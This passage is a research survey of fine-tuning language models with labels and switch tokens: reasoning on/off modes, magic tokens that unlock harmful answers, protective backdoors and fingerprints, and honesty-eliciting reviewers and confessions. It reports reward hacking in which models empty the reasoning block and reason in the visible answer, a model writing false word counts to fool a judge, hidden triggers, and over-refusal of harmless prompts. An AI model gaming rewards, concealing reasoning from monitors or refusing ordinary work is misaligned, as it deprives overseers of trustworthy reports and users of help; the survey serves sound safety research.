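More recent work uses labels mainly to make models more capable. Gao and colleagues put the web address of each document's site before the document's text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way scored an average of 56.7 on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, the same as a model trained without the addresses after 240 billion. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, which suggests that the main benefit comes from learning which documents belong together.

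The model also came to depend on the labels. When every training document carried an address, the model averaged 50.3 on prompts without one, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. This fits the artificial-language experiments, in which models with labels did worse on short unlabelled prompts. Gao and colleagues solved the problem by leaving out the addresses for the last 10% of training.

After that, the addresses still affected the model's behaviour. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text much less toxic. The model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also worked, so the model could apply what it had learned to labels it had never seen.

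A source label comes closer to selecting a persona than UL2's tokens do, because text from one site tends to share a tone, a level of accuracy and a set of attitudes. But the researchers measured only toxicity and accuracy under different web addresses, which is too little to show that the label selects a persona.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, labelled quality instead of source, on a larger scale. They had another language model grade documents on writing, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then turned the grades into five labels from "low" to "high". They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch and labelled only the mathematics and code. It scored 48.7 on average, compared with 43.1 for an unlabelled model, and 50.2 on school mathematics, compared with 35.8. Both models had the same choice of prefixes at test time,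 so better prompting alone doesn't explain the gain.

In a related experiment that continued the training of an existing model, most of the benefit depended on the label. Without it, the labelled model performed about as well as one with ordinary training. Testing such a model without its quality label could therefore substantially underestimate what it can do, which matters if the test is meant to find dangerous abilities. On a general mixture of data, replacing the five labels with full written critiques raised the average further, from 53.1 to 55.7, but lowered the score on one of the two mathematics tests.

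### Does a label preserve the behaviour it marks?

Labelling harmful text instead of removing it seems to preserve the harmful behaviour and make the label a way to turn it on, because a model that minimises its loss must still predict the harmful text well whenever the label is present. If the developer keeps the label secret, the label meets the definition of a hidden trigger.

Supporters of labelling reply that a model needs to see harmful text in order to recognise it. In Maini and colleagues' comparison, training on only the safest text raised the harmful compliance rate by five points, which supports this view. Safe Beam Search also depends on recognition, because a model that had never seen the warning tag couldn't predict it. Inoculation prompting later applied a similar idea to fine-tuning.

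Filtering can also discard a lot of useful text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that common quality filters, alone or combined, left between 13% and 50% of the original pool, and that pretraining was surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. Automatic judges also make mistakes. One that Maini and colleagues tried but did not adopt gave an article about motorised sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5 for supposedly suggesting self-harm, so a strict filter would have deleted the article.

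Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, learning the removed subject took about 7,000 times more compute after filtering, and other abilities suffered less than with document filtering. The method took little compute and became more effective with scale. They could still train the models to behave well on medical questions, which weakens the argument that a model must study a subject to handle it safely.

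The better choice probably depends on what makes the text harmful. A label has an advantage for insults, since almost any model can produce an insult and the ability to recognise one is useful. For instructions that would help someone build a weapon, the danger is the knowledge, and a label leaves it in the model. Access also matters, because a company that serves a model from its own computers can block the bad token, as Korbak and colleagues did, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the block. Before releasing weights, a developer who has used such labels should measure the model's behaviour under both the bad token and the setting meant for users.

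## Fine-tuning experiments: switching reasoning on and off

Developers usually add the reasoning switch late in training by fine-tuning a model on examples with and without written-out reasoning. Researchers can check how well the switch works because reasoning makes answers longer and adds words such as "wait" and "hmm" where the model reconsiders a step.

### Training both modes into one model

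Developers usually teach a model to reason first and to skip reasoning later, and Qwen3 was trained in this order. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the developers began by discarding questions that an older model could answer without reasoning, so that Qwen3 wouldn't learn to guess. Reinforcement learning then raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. When the developers later mixed in non-thinking examples, they had the model write the thinking examples itself to preserve its ability to reason.

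The smaller Qwen3 models learned the switch from larger ones in two stages. They first learned to imitate a larger model's answers under both flags. They then generated their own answers in one mode or the other, while training moved their token probabilities towards the larger model's. This took a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure.

Other developers have built the switch differently. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model that writes its reasoning as a separate message with a mode label in the header. In non-reasoning mode, the model omits that message instead of writing an empty block.

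*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) starts from two fine-tuned models, one for each mode, and takes a weighted average of their parameters:

θ = α · θ(thinking) + (1 − α) · θ(non-thinking)

The averaged model performed reasonably well but sometimes confused the modes, for example by opening a reasoning block and never closing it. The developers then fine-tuned it on prompts that each had one answer per mode.

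### How well Qwen3's switch works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. They tested the models on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), AIME24 (30 harder problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

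| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
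| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives the count of 646 for AIME24, but its tables show that it belongs to MATH500.)

Switching thinking off makes the answers much shorter and removes almost all reflection words. With about ten answers per problem, the AIME24 counts come to roughly 41 reflection words per answer with thinking on and 0.6 with it off. But the non-thinking answers on AIME24 are still more than twice as long as the older model's. In one of them, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty, worked through the problem in the visible answer, wrote "Wait", corrected itself and still got the answer wrong.

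Wang and colleagues also used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to classify answers from three sizes of Qwen3 as having no reasoning, explicit reasoning (inside the block) or implicit reasoning (in the visible answer, with the block empty). It labelled 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers as having implicit reasoning. When they later gave it answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it found no reasoning.

These percentages probably overstate how much the thinking mode leaks. The example prompt in the paper asks the model to reason step by step, so some of the visible working comes from following that instruction. The label for implicit reasoning also mentions an empty block, which Qwen2.5's answers don't have, so the judge may have reacted partly to the format. Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in much more than its mode switch. A fair test needs models that differ only in whether they learned one mode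 or both.

### A matched comparison

Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on 80,000 mathematics examples. They trained one copy only on thinking examples, one only on non-thinking examples, and the third, the hybrid, on five thinking examples for every four non-thinking ones.

| Model and mode, on MATH500 | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
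|---|---|---|---|
| Pure thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid, thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Pure non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Hybrid, non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

The hybrid's thinking mode was nearly as good as the thinking specialist. In non-thinking mode, its answers were seven times as long as the non-thinking specialist's and contained about 13 reflection words each. They were also correct far more often, so the leaked reasoning was useful.

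The AIME24 results for the hybrid's non-thinking mode are unreliable. The main comparison lists 5% accuracy and 854 tokens, the same figures the appendix gives for a different model. Another appendix table, whose other results match this hybrid's, lists 23.3% and 5,744 tokens, which fit the MATH500 pattern much better.

### What makes the switch work better

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different sets of training data. Each row below compares two versions that differ in one respect and shows how the non-thinking mode did on MATH500.

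| Change | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode instead of the same ones | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2% → 56.1% |
| Two non-thinking examples per thinking example instead of a near-even mix | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first and then a mixture, instead of a mixture throughout | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

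All four changes shortened the answers. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as largely stable, but using different questions cost seven points here and training in two phases cost eleven. (The last three rows used 80,000 examples. With 40,000, using different questions cost almost nothing, and with 140,000 neither did two-phase training.)

As the share of non-thinking examples rose from just under half to two thirds and then four fifths, the thinking-mode score on AIME24 fell from 27.7% to 25.0% and then 20.6%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 20.3% to 13.3% and then 5.3%. The total number of examples was fixed, so each added non-thinking example replaced a thinking one.

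The result for different questions is surprising, because the loss argument in the theory section suggests that pairing should strengthen the switch by forcing the model to rely on the token. One possible explanation is that an unpaired set covers about twice as many questions as a paired set of the same size. The effect was also small and inconsistent for Llama, so the result isn't strong evidence against the paired data that A.X K1's developers chose.

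More training data did much less to shorten non-thinking answers outside mathematics, the only subject in the training set. On GPQA, a science benchmark, these answers still averaged 4,583 tokens after training on 140,000 examples, compared with 977 for the model before fine-tuning.

The final recipe combined 140,000 paired examples with two-phase training. Compared with training on 80,000 mixed examples, it shortened non-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reduced reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. More data alone accounts for 310 tokens of the 500-token reduction. The reflection-word count is noisy, since another evaluation of the recipe found 1,535.

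On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the recipe halved the length of non-thinking answers, but their accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The earlier version apparently scored higher because it still reasoned in non-thinking mode. A developer who wants to switch reasoning off completely may have to accept less accurate answers in that mode.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two modes interfere with each other during training. Thinking examples are long and dominate the updates to the model, which makes the short style harder to learn. Training in two phases would help because the model can already reason when the second phase begins and only has to learn when to do so. They say they haven't tested this explanation.

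### Separate parameters for each mode

If interference is the problem, giving each mode its own parameters should help. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang et al.) tries this. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Path-Lock Expert gives each mode its own copy of every feed-forward part, while the modes share everything else, including attention. The last flag in the prompt determines which copies the model uses for the whole answer.

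The paper also works out when interference would occur in an ordinary model. Let g₀ be the gradient of the non-thinking loss with respect to the feed-forward parameters (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and let g₁ be the same for the thinking loss. The two modes make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the data. A small training step on the mixture makes the non-thinking mode worse if

g₀ · g₁ < −(π₀ / π₁) |g₀|²

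With equal shares, this means that the two gradients pull in opposing directions and the thinking gradient is larger. Long reasoning examples could plausibly produce such a gradient. With separate copies, g₁ never updates the non-thinking parameters, although the modes can still interfere through the shared attention. The formula gives the condition for interference but does not establish that interference happened in these models.

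The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 27,000 examples of each kind, once with the new design's separate parameters and once with ordinary shared ones. On AIME24, separate parameters raised non-thinking accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%, cut the average answer from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens and reduced reflection words from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer. Thinking accuracy was about the same, at 61.3% compared with 60.0%. On three other tests, non-thinking accuracy stayed within a point and answers were 32% to 71% shorter.

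The paper reports a larger gain for Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.3% to 26.0% on AIME24, but this comparison looks less well matched. Several of the baseline's scores are identical to those in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, whose recipe used a different, larger dataset.

A separate experiment supports the interference idea more directly. Starting from a Qwen3 model with no fine-tuning, the researchers trained a specialist for each mode and a Path-Lock model on the combined data. On AIME24, the non-thinking specialist averaged 941 tokens and 0.07 reflection words per answer, while the Path-Lock model in non-thinking mode averaged 1,244 and 0.09. In thinking mode, the Path-Lock model roughly matched the thinking specialist. Averaging the two specialists' parameters produced a model with 3.76 reflection words per answer and less than half the thinking specialist's accuracy. This is consistent with the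 mode confusion described in *A.X K1 Technical Report*.

The design needs about 1.67 times the storage of an ordinary model, though two separate models would need twice the storage. It takes no more computation per token, but the implementation can't process thinking and non-thinking requests in the same batch.

Some leakage remained, especially when the starting model already reasoned at length. On AIME24, answers averaged 0.02 reflection words for a model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.39 for one built on the hybrid Qwen3-4B. The researchers suspect that the shared attention carries reasoning habits over from earlier training.

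### When training rewards hidden reasoning

Reinforcement learning can make leakage much worse. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose a mode for each question. To save tokens, developers give a larger reward for a correct answer without thinking. In one common scheme, a correct answer earns 2 points without thinking and 1 with it, while a wrong answer earns −1 without thinking and 0 with it.

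The training software uses the first token to decide which mode the model used. If the answer starts with the marker that closes the reasoning block, it counts as non-thinking. The model can then score highest by closing the block immediately, which gets it the larger reward for non-thinking answers, and reasoning at length in the visible answer. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way the developer didn't intend.

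Gan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under this scheme and measured how often its supposedly non-thinking answers contained words typical of reasoning. The rate rose from 3.9% after 100 training steps to 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. The first-stage version of AutoThink, an earlier model trained with the same kind of reward, wrote almost as much on AIME24 in its nominal non-thinking mode (10,845 tokens on average) as in its thinking mode (11,976).

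A fixed limit on the length of non-thinking answers only partly solves this, because reasoning about an easy question can take fewer tokens than a direct solution to a hard one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question. They average the length of the part after the reasoning block in the model's thinking answers to that question, and allow a non-thinking answer up to twice that length. If there are no thinking answers to measure, the limit is 1,000 tokens. Anything longer earns −2, even if it is correct.

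With this limit, the rate of reasoning words was 5.1% after 500 steps. Non-thinking answers averaged 837 tokens across five mathematics tests, compared with 6,736 for thinking answers. Overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, and the model used less than half as many tokens as before training. Another method, Thinkless, leaked even less, but it first needed fine-tuning on about two million examples.

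Counting particular words is an imperfect check because a model could learn to reason without them. The length limit is harder to evade, but it restricts only how much the model writes, not what kind of writing it does. The model in these experiments also picks its own mode, so they don't show what happens when a user sets the flag. Qwen3's later training did reward the model for following the flags and using the right markers. If such a reward checks only the markers, the model gets the same reward for a direct answer as for reasoning that has moved outside the block.

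### Splitting the modes and joining them again

In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team temporarily dropped the switch, announcing that it would train thinking and non-thinking models separately to get the best quality from each. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has no mode switch. The team didn't mention leakage in the announcement, so quality is the only reason we can confidently attribute to them.

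Splitting the models didn't produce a short direct-answer mode either. Wang and colleagues tested the matching non-thinking model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had no reasoning block but reasoned at length in its answers. It averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME24 and scored 63.3%, close to what the original hybrid Qwen3-4B achieved with thinking on. Adding the old /no_think flag, which this model doesn't officially support, lowered the average to 7,950 tokens and the score to 56.7%.

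The switch later returned in Qwen3.5. DeepSeek also combined the two modes in one model, V3.1, after previously offering a reasoning model, R1, alongside the ordinary V3. When Ning and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on AIME 2025, the model averaged about 23,100 tokens with thinking on and still wrote 12,800 with it off.

Across five tests of mathematics, science and code, turning thinking off cut Qwen3.5-9B's output from 16,400 tokens to 5,500 and left accuracy about the same, at 42.4% compared with 40.9%. The equivalent setting on ByteDance's Seed-OSS cut output from 13,500 tokens to 915, and accuracy fell from 51.5% to 27.0%. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much they still write with thinking off.

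### What an empty reasoning block can't prove

The results are consistent with both modes sharing one policy, meaning one set of learned probabilities for what to write next, which the token shifts. Other influences can partly reverse that shift. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote more than four times as much on AIME24 as on the easier MATH500, apparently because difficult questions bring out reasoning even when the token makes it less likely.

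Leakage can also run in the other direction. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to give diagnosis codes as direct answers. Afterwards the models no longer reasoned before answering these questions, even in thinking mode. A company that fine-tunes a hybrid model for one task could therefore accidentally disable a mode.

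This makes it less likely that the reasoning switch switches between two separate characters, since habits trained in one mode keep appearing in the other. But these experiments only measured how models reason. Honesty, values and willingness to cause harm were not measured, and they may carry over between modes more or less than reasoning habits do.

The main consequence for safety testing is that a model that leaves its reasoning block empty may still reason in its visible answer, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in nearly all its answers to open-ended questions. A monitor that reads only the block would miss this reasoning. A tester who wants to know whether reasoning makes a model safer could also end up comparing a lot of reasoning with somewhat less, instead of none. To avoid this, the tester should record the length of the visible answers and check them for reasoning in both modes.

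## Fine-tuning experiments: tokens that switch safety behaviour or open an honest self-report

Reasoning that leaks from one mode into another usually makes the answer longer. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to refuse, give harmful answers or admit wrongdoing only when a switch triggers the behaviour, and leakage between these behaviours matters more.

### Three safety behaviours in one model

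Si and colleagues trained a model to give safe, unfiltered or refusing answers depending on a password-like string, which they call a "magic token". They had Qwen3-8B write all three kinds of answer to about 11,000 English safety prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on these answers mixed with nearly 40,000 ordinary conversations. They tested the model on five English test sets under each string and used a classifier to label the answers.

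| String in the system prompt | Safe and constructive | Harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

In safe mode, the model almost never gave harmful answers. Even on prompts designed to defeat safety training, only 3% of its answers were harmful. Safe answers were much more common in unfiltered mode. Some of them were responses to harmless questions, but on the harmful half of one mixed test set, 29% of the answers still weren't harmful. Qwen3's original safety training may have partly survived the fine-tuning.

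Si and colleagues also measured how far apart the behaviours are at the first token of the answer. For each answer, let a be the average distance between its first-token scores and those of answers with the same label, and let b be the average distance to the nearest group with a different label. The separation is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The average was 0.131 for the fine-tuned model and 0.033 for the original. This is weak evidence of separation. The higher score is still close to overlap, and it pools answers under three different strings, whereas the original model had only one setting. The labelled answers in the table are more convincing.

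The researchers trained the model to work with each of the three strings with thinking on or off, but they ran these tests only with thinking off. It is still unknown whether the safe string works as well when the model reasons first, and a company that deployed the model in thinking mode would need to find out.

### What happens if the string leaks

A wrong string doesn't unlock the harmful mode. Si and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained in English and Chinese, giving full marks for a safe, constructive answer, half for a refusal and none for a harmful answer. On the English tests it scored 97.5 out of 100 with the safe string, 90.8 with a random string and 94.0 with no system prompt, while the original model scored 78.3. Some of the safe training therefore carried over to prompts without the safe string, which is useful. Refusals and harmful answers both lower the score, so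 it's unclear how much of the drop from 97.5 came from each.

These tests cover someone who guesses the string, but not someone who has obtained it, for example through a careless employee or a leaked system prompt. That person could get harmful answers about two thirds of the time from a model that looks very safe in every test without the string. A company can change a stolen password in a minute, but this string is in the model's weights, so replacing it requires more training and checking that the old string no longer works.

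The researchers built the unfiltered mode so that a company could generate harmful text for its own safety tests. A separate internal model could do the same at a higher cost, without putting the harmful mode in the product.

### Switches in the answer and inside the network

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model on refusals that begin with a "refuse" token and other answers that begin with a "respond" token. The model learns to write the token itself, much as Korbak and colleagues' models learned to predict their good and bad tokens. Software can then make refusals more or less likely by intervening at that one position, without retraining. The researchers also tried five tokens for different reasons to refuse, which would let an operator be strict about one kind of request and lenient about another. The token makes a matching answer likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the researchers used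 another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, moved the switch inside the network, where nobody can type it. They added a module halfway through a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The module reads the prompt and sets a "safety bit" to 1 (help) or 0 (refuse), and the later layers write the answer accordingly. Training had two stages:

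1. The module learned to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe.
2. The later layers learned from 9,000 harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer under 1 and a refusal under 0.

The second stage worked very well. Setting the bit to 0 by hand made the model refuse every prompt in a test set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Setting it to 1 roughly restored the original behaviour. The model then helped with 95.2% of the harmless prompts (94.8% originally) and refused 39.0% of the harmful ones (42.0% originally).

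When the model set the bit itself, however, it refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but helped with only 32.8% of the harmless ones. For example, it refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process. The classifier had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out data from its own training sources, so the failure appeared only with less familiar prompts.

This over-refusal makes the main safety result hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues cut the average success rate across three sets of attacks from 24.1% to about 2%, but a model that refused everything would score 0%. Attacks that add text to the end of the prompt still succeeded 19% to 20% of the time on one test set, compared with 6% against a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the helpful answers. The module also lowered the score on school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%.

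The behaviour a switch can release matters at least as much as how well the developer hides the switch, and this gives the safety bit one clear advantage over magic tokens. Someone who takes control of the bit and sets it to 1 gets back the original model with its original refusals, because the training data contained no harmful answers, whereas someone who steals the unfiltered string gets behaviour that the developer deliberately trained.

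### The chat template as a safety switch

A developer can also create a safety switch without meaning to. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics and varied only the template around the questions. One template included Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful and safe, and another left it out. The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale.

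| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Most harmful answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning, the obvious choice, produced the largest number of harmful answers. Adding it only after fine-tuning produced the fewest, and the model kept most of its improvement in mathematics. The new skill carried over from one template to the other, but most of the damage to safety was limited to the template used in training. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the same change reduced the share of the most harmful answers from 27.0% to 4.5%.

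Using different templates for fine-tuning and testing isn't enough by itself to preserve safety. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with one safety prompt and tested with another, safety still fell noticeably. Fine-tuning on mathematics under a safety prompt may teach the model that such prompts have little to do with refusing, but the researchers say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

Harmful requests that resembled the training data could also reveal the damage. The researchers wrote 100 that began like the mathematics problems used in fine-tuning. With the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and use, the model gave the worst kind of answer to 38% of them. Mixing about 2,500 examples of safe responses into the training data almost eliminated such answers to direct requests, but only reduced the rate on the disguised requests to 12%. Leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning reduced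 the rate on disguised requests to 5%, even without those examples.

A safety score applies to a model together with its template. The best combination in the table produced very harmful answers 1.1% of the time, but the same model produced them 11.0% of the time without the safety prompt. An application builder who replaces the system prompt could cause this increase without changing the weights.

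The closest later evidence comes from a test of SafeTrigger, a defence from the same period that uses this effect deliberately. A company that fine-tunes models for customers adds about ten examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data, each with a secret prompt, and then silently puts that prompt before every request. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, retested SafeTrigger on Llama 2. Harmful requests succeeded 5.5% of the time, and 7% to 8% of the time after more fine-tuning on ordinary data. When a customer planted a competing trigger for harmful behaviour, the rate rose to 18.8% even with the secret prompt in place. SafeTrigger also lowered scores on most general tests, with school mathematics falling from 24.0% to 18.4%. A template can therefore protect fairly well against accidental damage, but less well against a customer who controls the training data.

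### Should anyone call a backdoor "positive"?

Some researchers call protective switches like SafeTrigger "positive backdoors" and argue for them mostly on practical grounds. More people now own and fine-tune models and want to protect them from theft and misuse, but applying cryptography to a large model takes a lot of computation. A hidden switch needs only a little extra training. In Instructional Fingerprinting, for example, the owner trains the model to answer fewer than ten secret prompts with an identifying phrase. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the owner can use these prompts to show where it came from. When Li and Kim retested the method, every fingerprint survived further fine-tuning, even after they had removed 20% of the model's parameters.

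Li and Kim want researchers to drop the term because it suggests that a mechanism is safe if its creator meant well. They propose "Secret Alignment" instead, and argue that everyone should assume such switches are insecure until standard tests show otherwise. The tests would check whether the switch works, whether it harms normal behaviour, whether it survives more training and resists attack, what resources it needs, and whether it has side effects in use.

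The researchers' own retests give good reasons for caution. The fingerprint phrase appeared in 0.7% of texts the model generated without a prompt, compared with the 0.05% its inventors had reported. When they used a random secret in a format similar to the real one, the phrase appeared more than half the time, so the model had evidently learned to respond to the format as much as to the secret.

Magic tokens seem less prone to this, since the model stayed fairly safe when given a random string. This may be because Si and colleagues trained three strings in the same position with different answers, so the model had to respond to the string itself. But they tested a different model, and their result doesn't rule out that it would respond to strings that closely resemble the real one.

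SudoLM, a third protective method, is supposed to reveal restricted knowledge only to users with a secret key. In the retest, a version that restricted medical knowledge let through 0.3% of direct questions without the key. When the testers wrote the start of the model's answer, the figure rose to 45.7%. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions also cut the access control's accuracy from 93.0% to 71.5%.

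Li and Kim attribute the differences to what each switch has to do. A fingerprint only requires the model to memorise one phrase, which interferes little with anything else and survives training, though the model can produce it by accident. With SudoLM, the model has to recognise whether a question is restricted and then check for the key, and the behaviour covers a whole subject. Such broad switches overlap with normal use and are easier to damage or bypass. The explanation fits these three methods, but three is a small sample for a general rule.

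Some security researchers would go further and object that even a neutral name legitimises a method of attack, and that ordinary access controls and monitoring give stronger guarantees than trained behaviour. Li and Kim don't dispute the second point, but they expect companies to use hidden switches anyway because the switches are cheap and easy to add.

Their demand for evidence is more persuasive than their new name, since "alignment" also sounds reassuring. A protective switch is still a backdoor if its owner hides it from users or testers. The owner could instead disclose that the switch exists and give the string only to independent testers.

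### A second persona that reviews the first

Other researchers have used fine-tuning to get honest reports from a model that hides its behaviour. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an "honest persona" to review the model's own answers. The persona's training is stored in an adapter, a small set of added weights that software can switch on and off. A review proceeds as follows:

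1. The model answers the user with the adapter off.
2. Software removes the token that ends the answer and puts a new token in its place.
3. After this token, it adds a short instruction to review the answer for a particular problem.
4. With the adapter on, the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".
5. Software deletes the review from the conversation, so it can't affect later answers.

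Training data was hard to get because nobody can see what a model "knew" when it misbehaved. The researchers gave the model each task with either a neutral system prompt or one that encouraged a fault, such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw both prompts, then wrote the reviews for the model to learn from. A reviewer who saw only the answer would have known less, so the researchers hoped the model would learn to use its own internal information.

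The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to exploit fictional biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. One such bias was a preference for answers that mention a country's population. With the same review instructions but no adapter, the model never admitted exploiting a bias. With the adapter on, the best version caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't.

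An ordinary Llama model with no knowledge of the fictional biases caught 46.1% of the bad answers just by reading them, so the fairer comparison is between 46.1% and 96.6%. Inside knowledge of the biases probably explains much of that gap, because the reviews often named the exact bias. The result held when the researchers left all topics related to reward exploitation out of the training data. However, they trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four review instructions.

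Dietz and colleagues added the token and switched on the adapter together, so their experiment doesn't show that a token alone can create a persona. In the best version, the adapter was active while the model reread the whole conversation, including the text before the token. They also tried switching it on only from the token onwards. With one set of training data, this version caught 78.0% of bad answers and cleared 91.5% of clean ones. With another, it caught 96.6% and cleared 78.0%. But the weights still changed at the token. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to use the adapter without the token, and train the token into a model with no switchable weights.

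There is some evidence that an adapter can work without a special token. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour when an auditor asks an ordinary question. The adapter detected all seven behaviours they tested. They trained it quite differently, so their result shows only that some self-reports of this kind don't need a special token.

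The reviewer could be a second persona, but the evidence also fits a general skill at reviewing. A smaller model reviewed answers on topics outside its training with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 93.9% on familiar ones, although it was poor at spotting invented statistics unless trained to do so. The reviewer also withstood 30 attempts to trick only the main model, but an automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly succeeded after about four attempts on average. The researchers didn't test whether the reviewer has different values on matters other than its own answers.

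A self-report can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with questions about four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. For each trait, the model falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that when an earlier reporting adapter missed the real behaviour, it described a wrong one more than 95% of the time. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a method produces confessions from models that lack the behaviour before relying on a confession.

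### Confessions with a separate reward

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI tried to get honest reports from the same model that writes the answers. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user, and a system message then asks it for a confession. This request works as a mode token made of ordinary text. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

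During training, a separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for confessing.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI calculates this rate over all answers, including those with nothing to confess. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed would be about 9% if the model had misbehaved in half of its answers, for example, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth.

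Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why training should usually favour honest confessions. It does so if an honest confession is more likely to convince the judge than a false one. Admitting to a cheat is easy to back up with evidence, so an honest confession should be likely to convince the judge even when the original task was very hard. In one experiment, a weak judge that was bad at counting words graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts into its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

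Critics have used the same reasoning to show where the method could fail. If a judge would notice subtle tampering only 0.1% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time, then r is 99.9% and q is 95%, so training favours concealment. Confessions should therefore work less well for subtle cheating, which auditors most need to hear about, than for obvious cheating.

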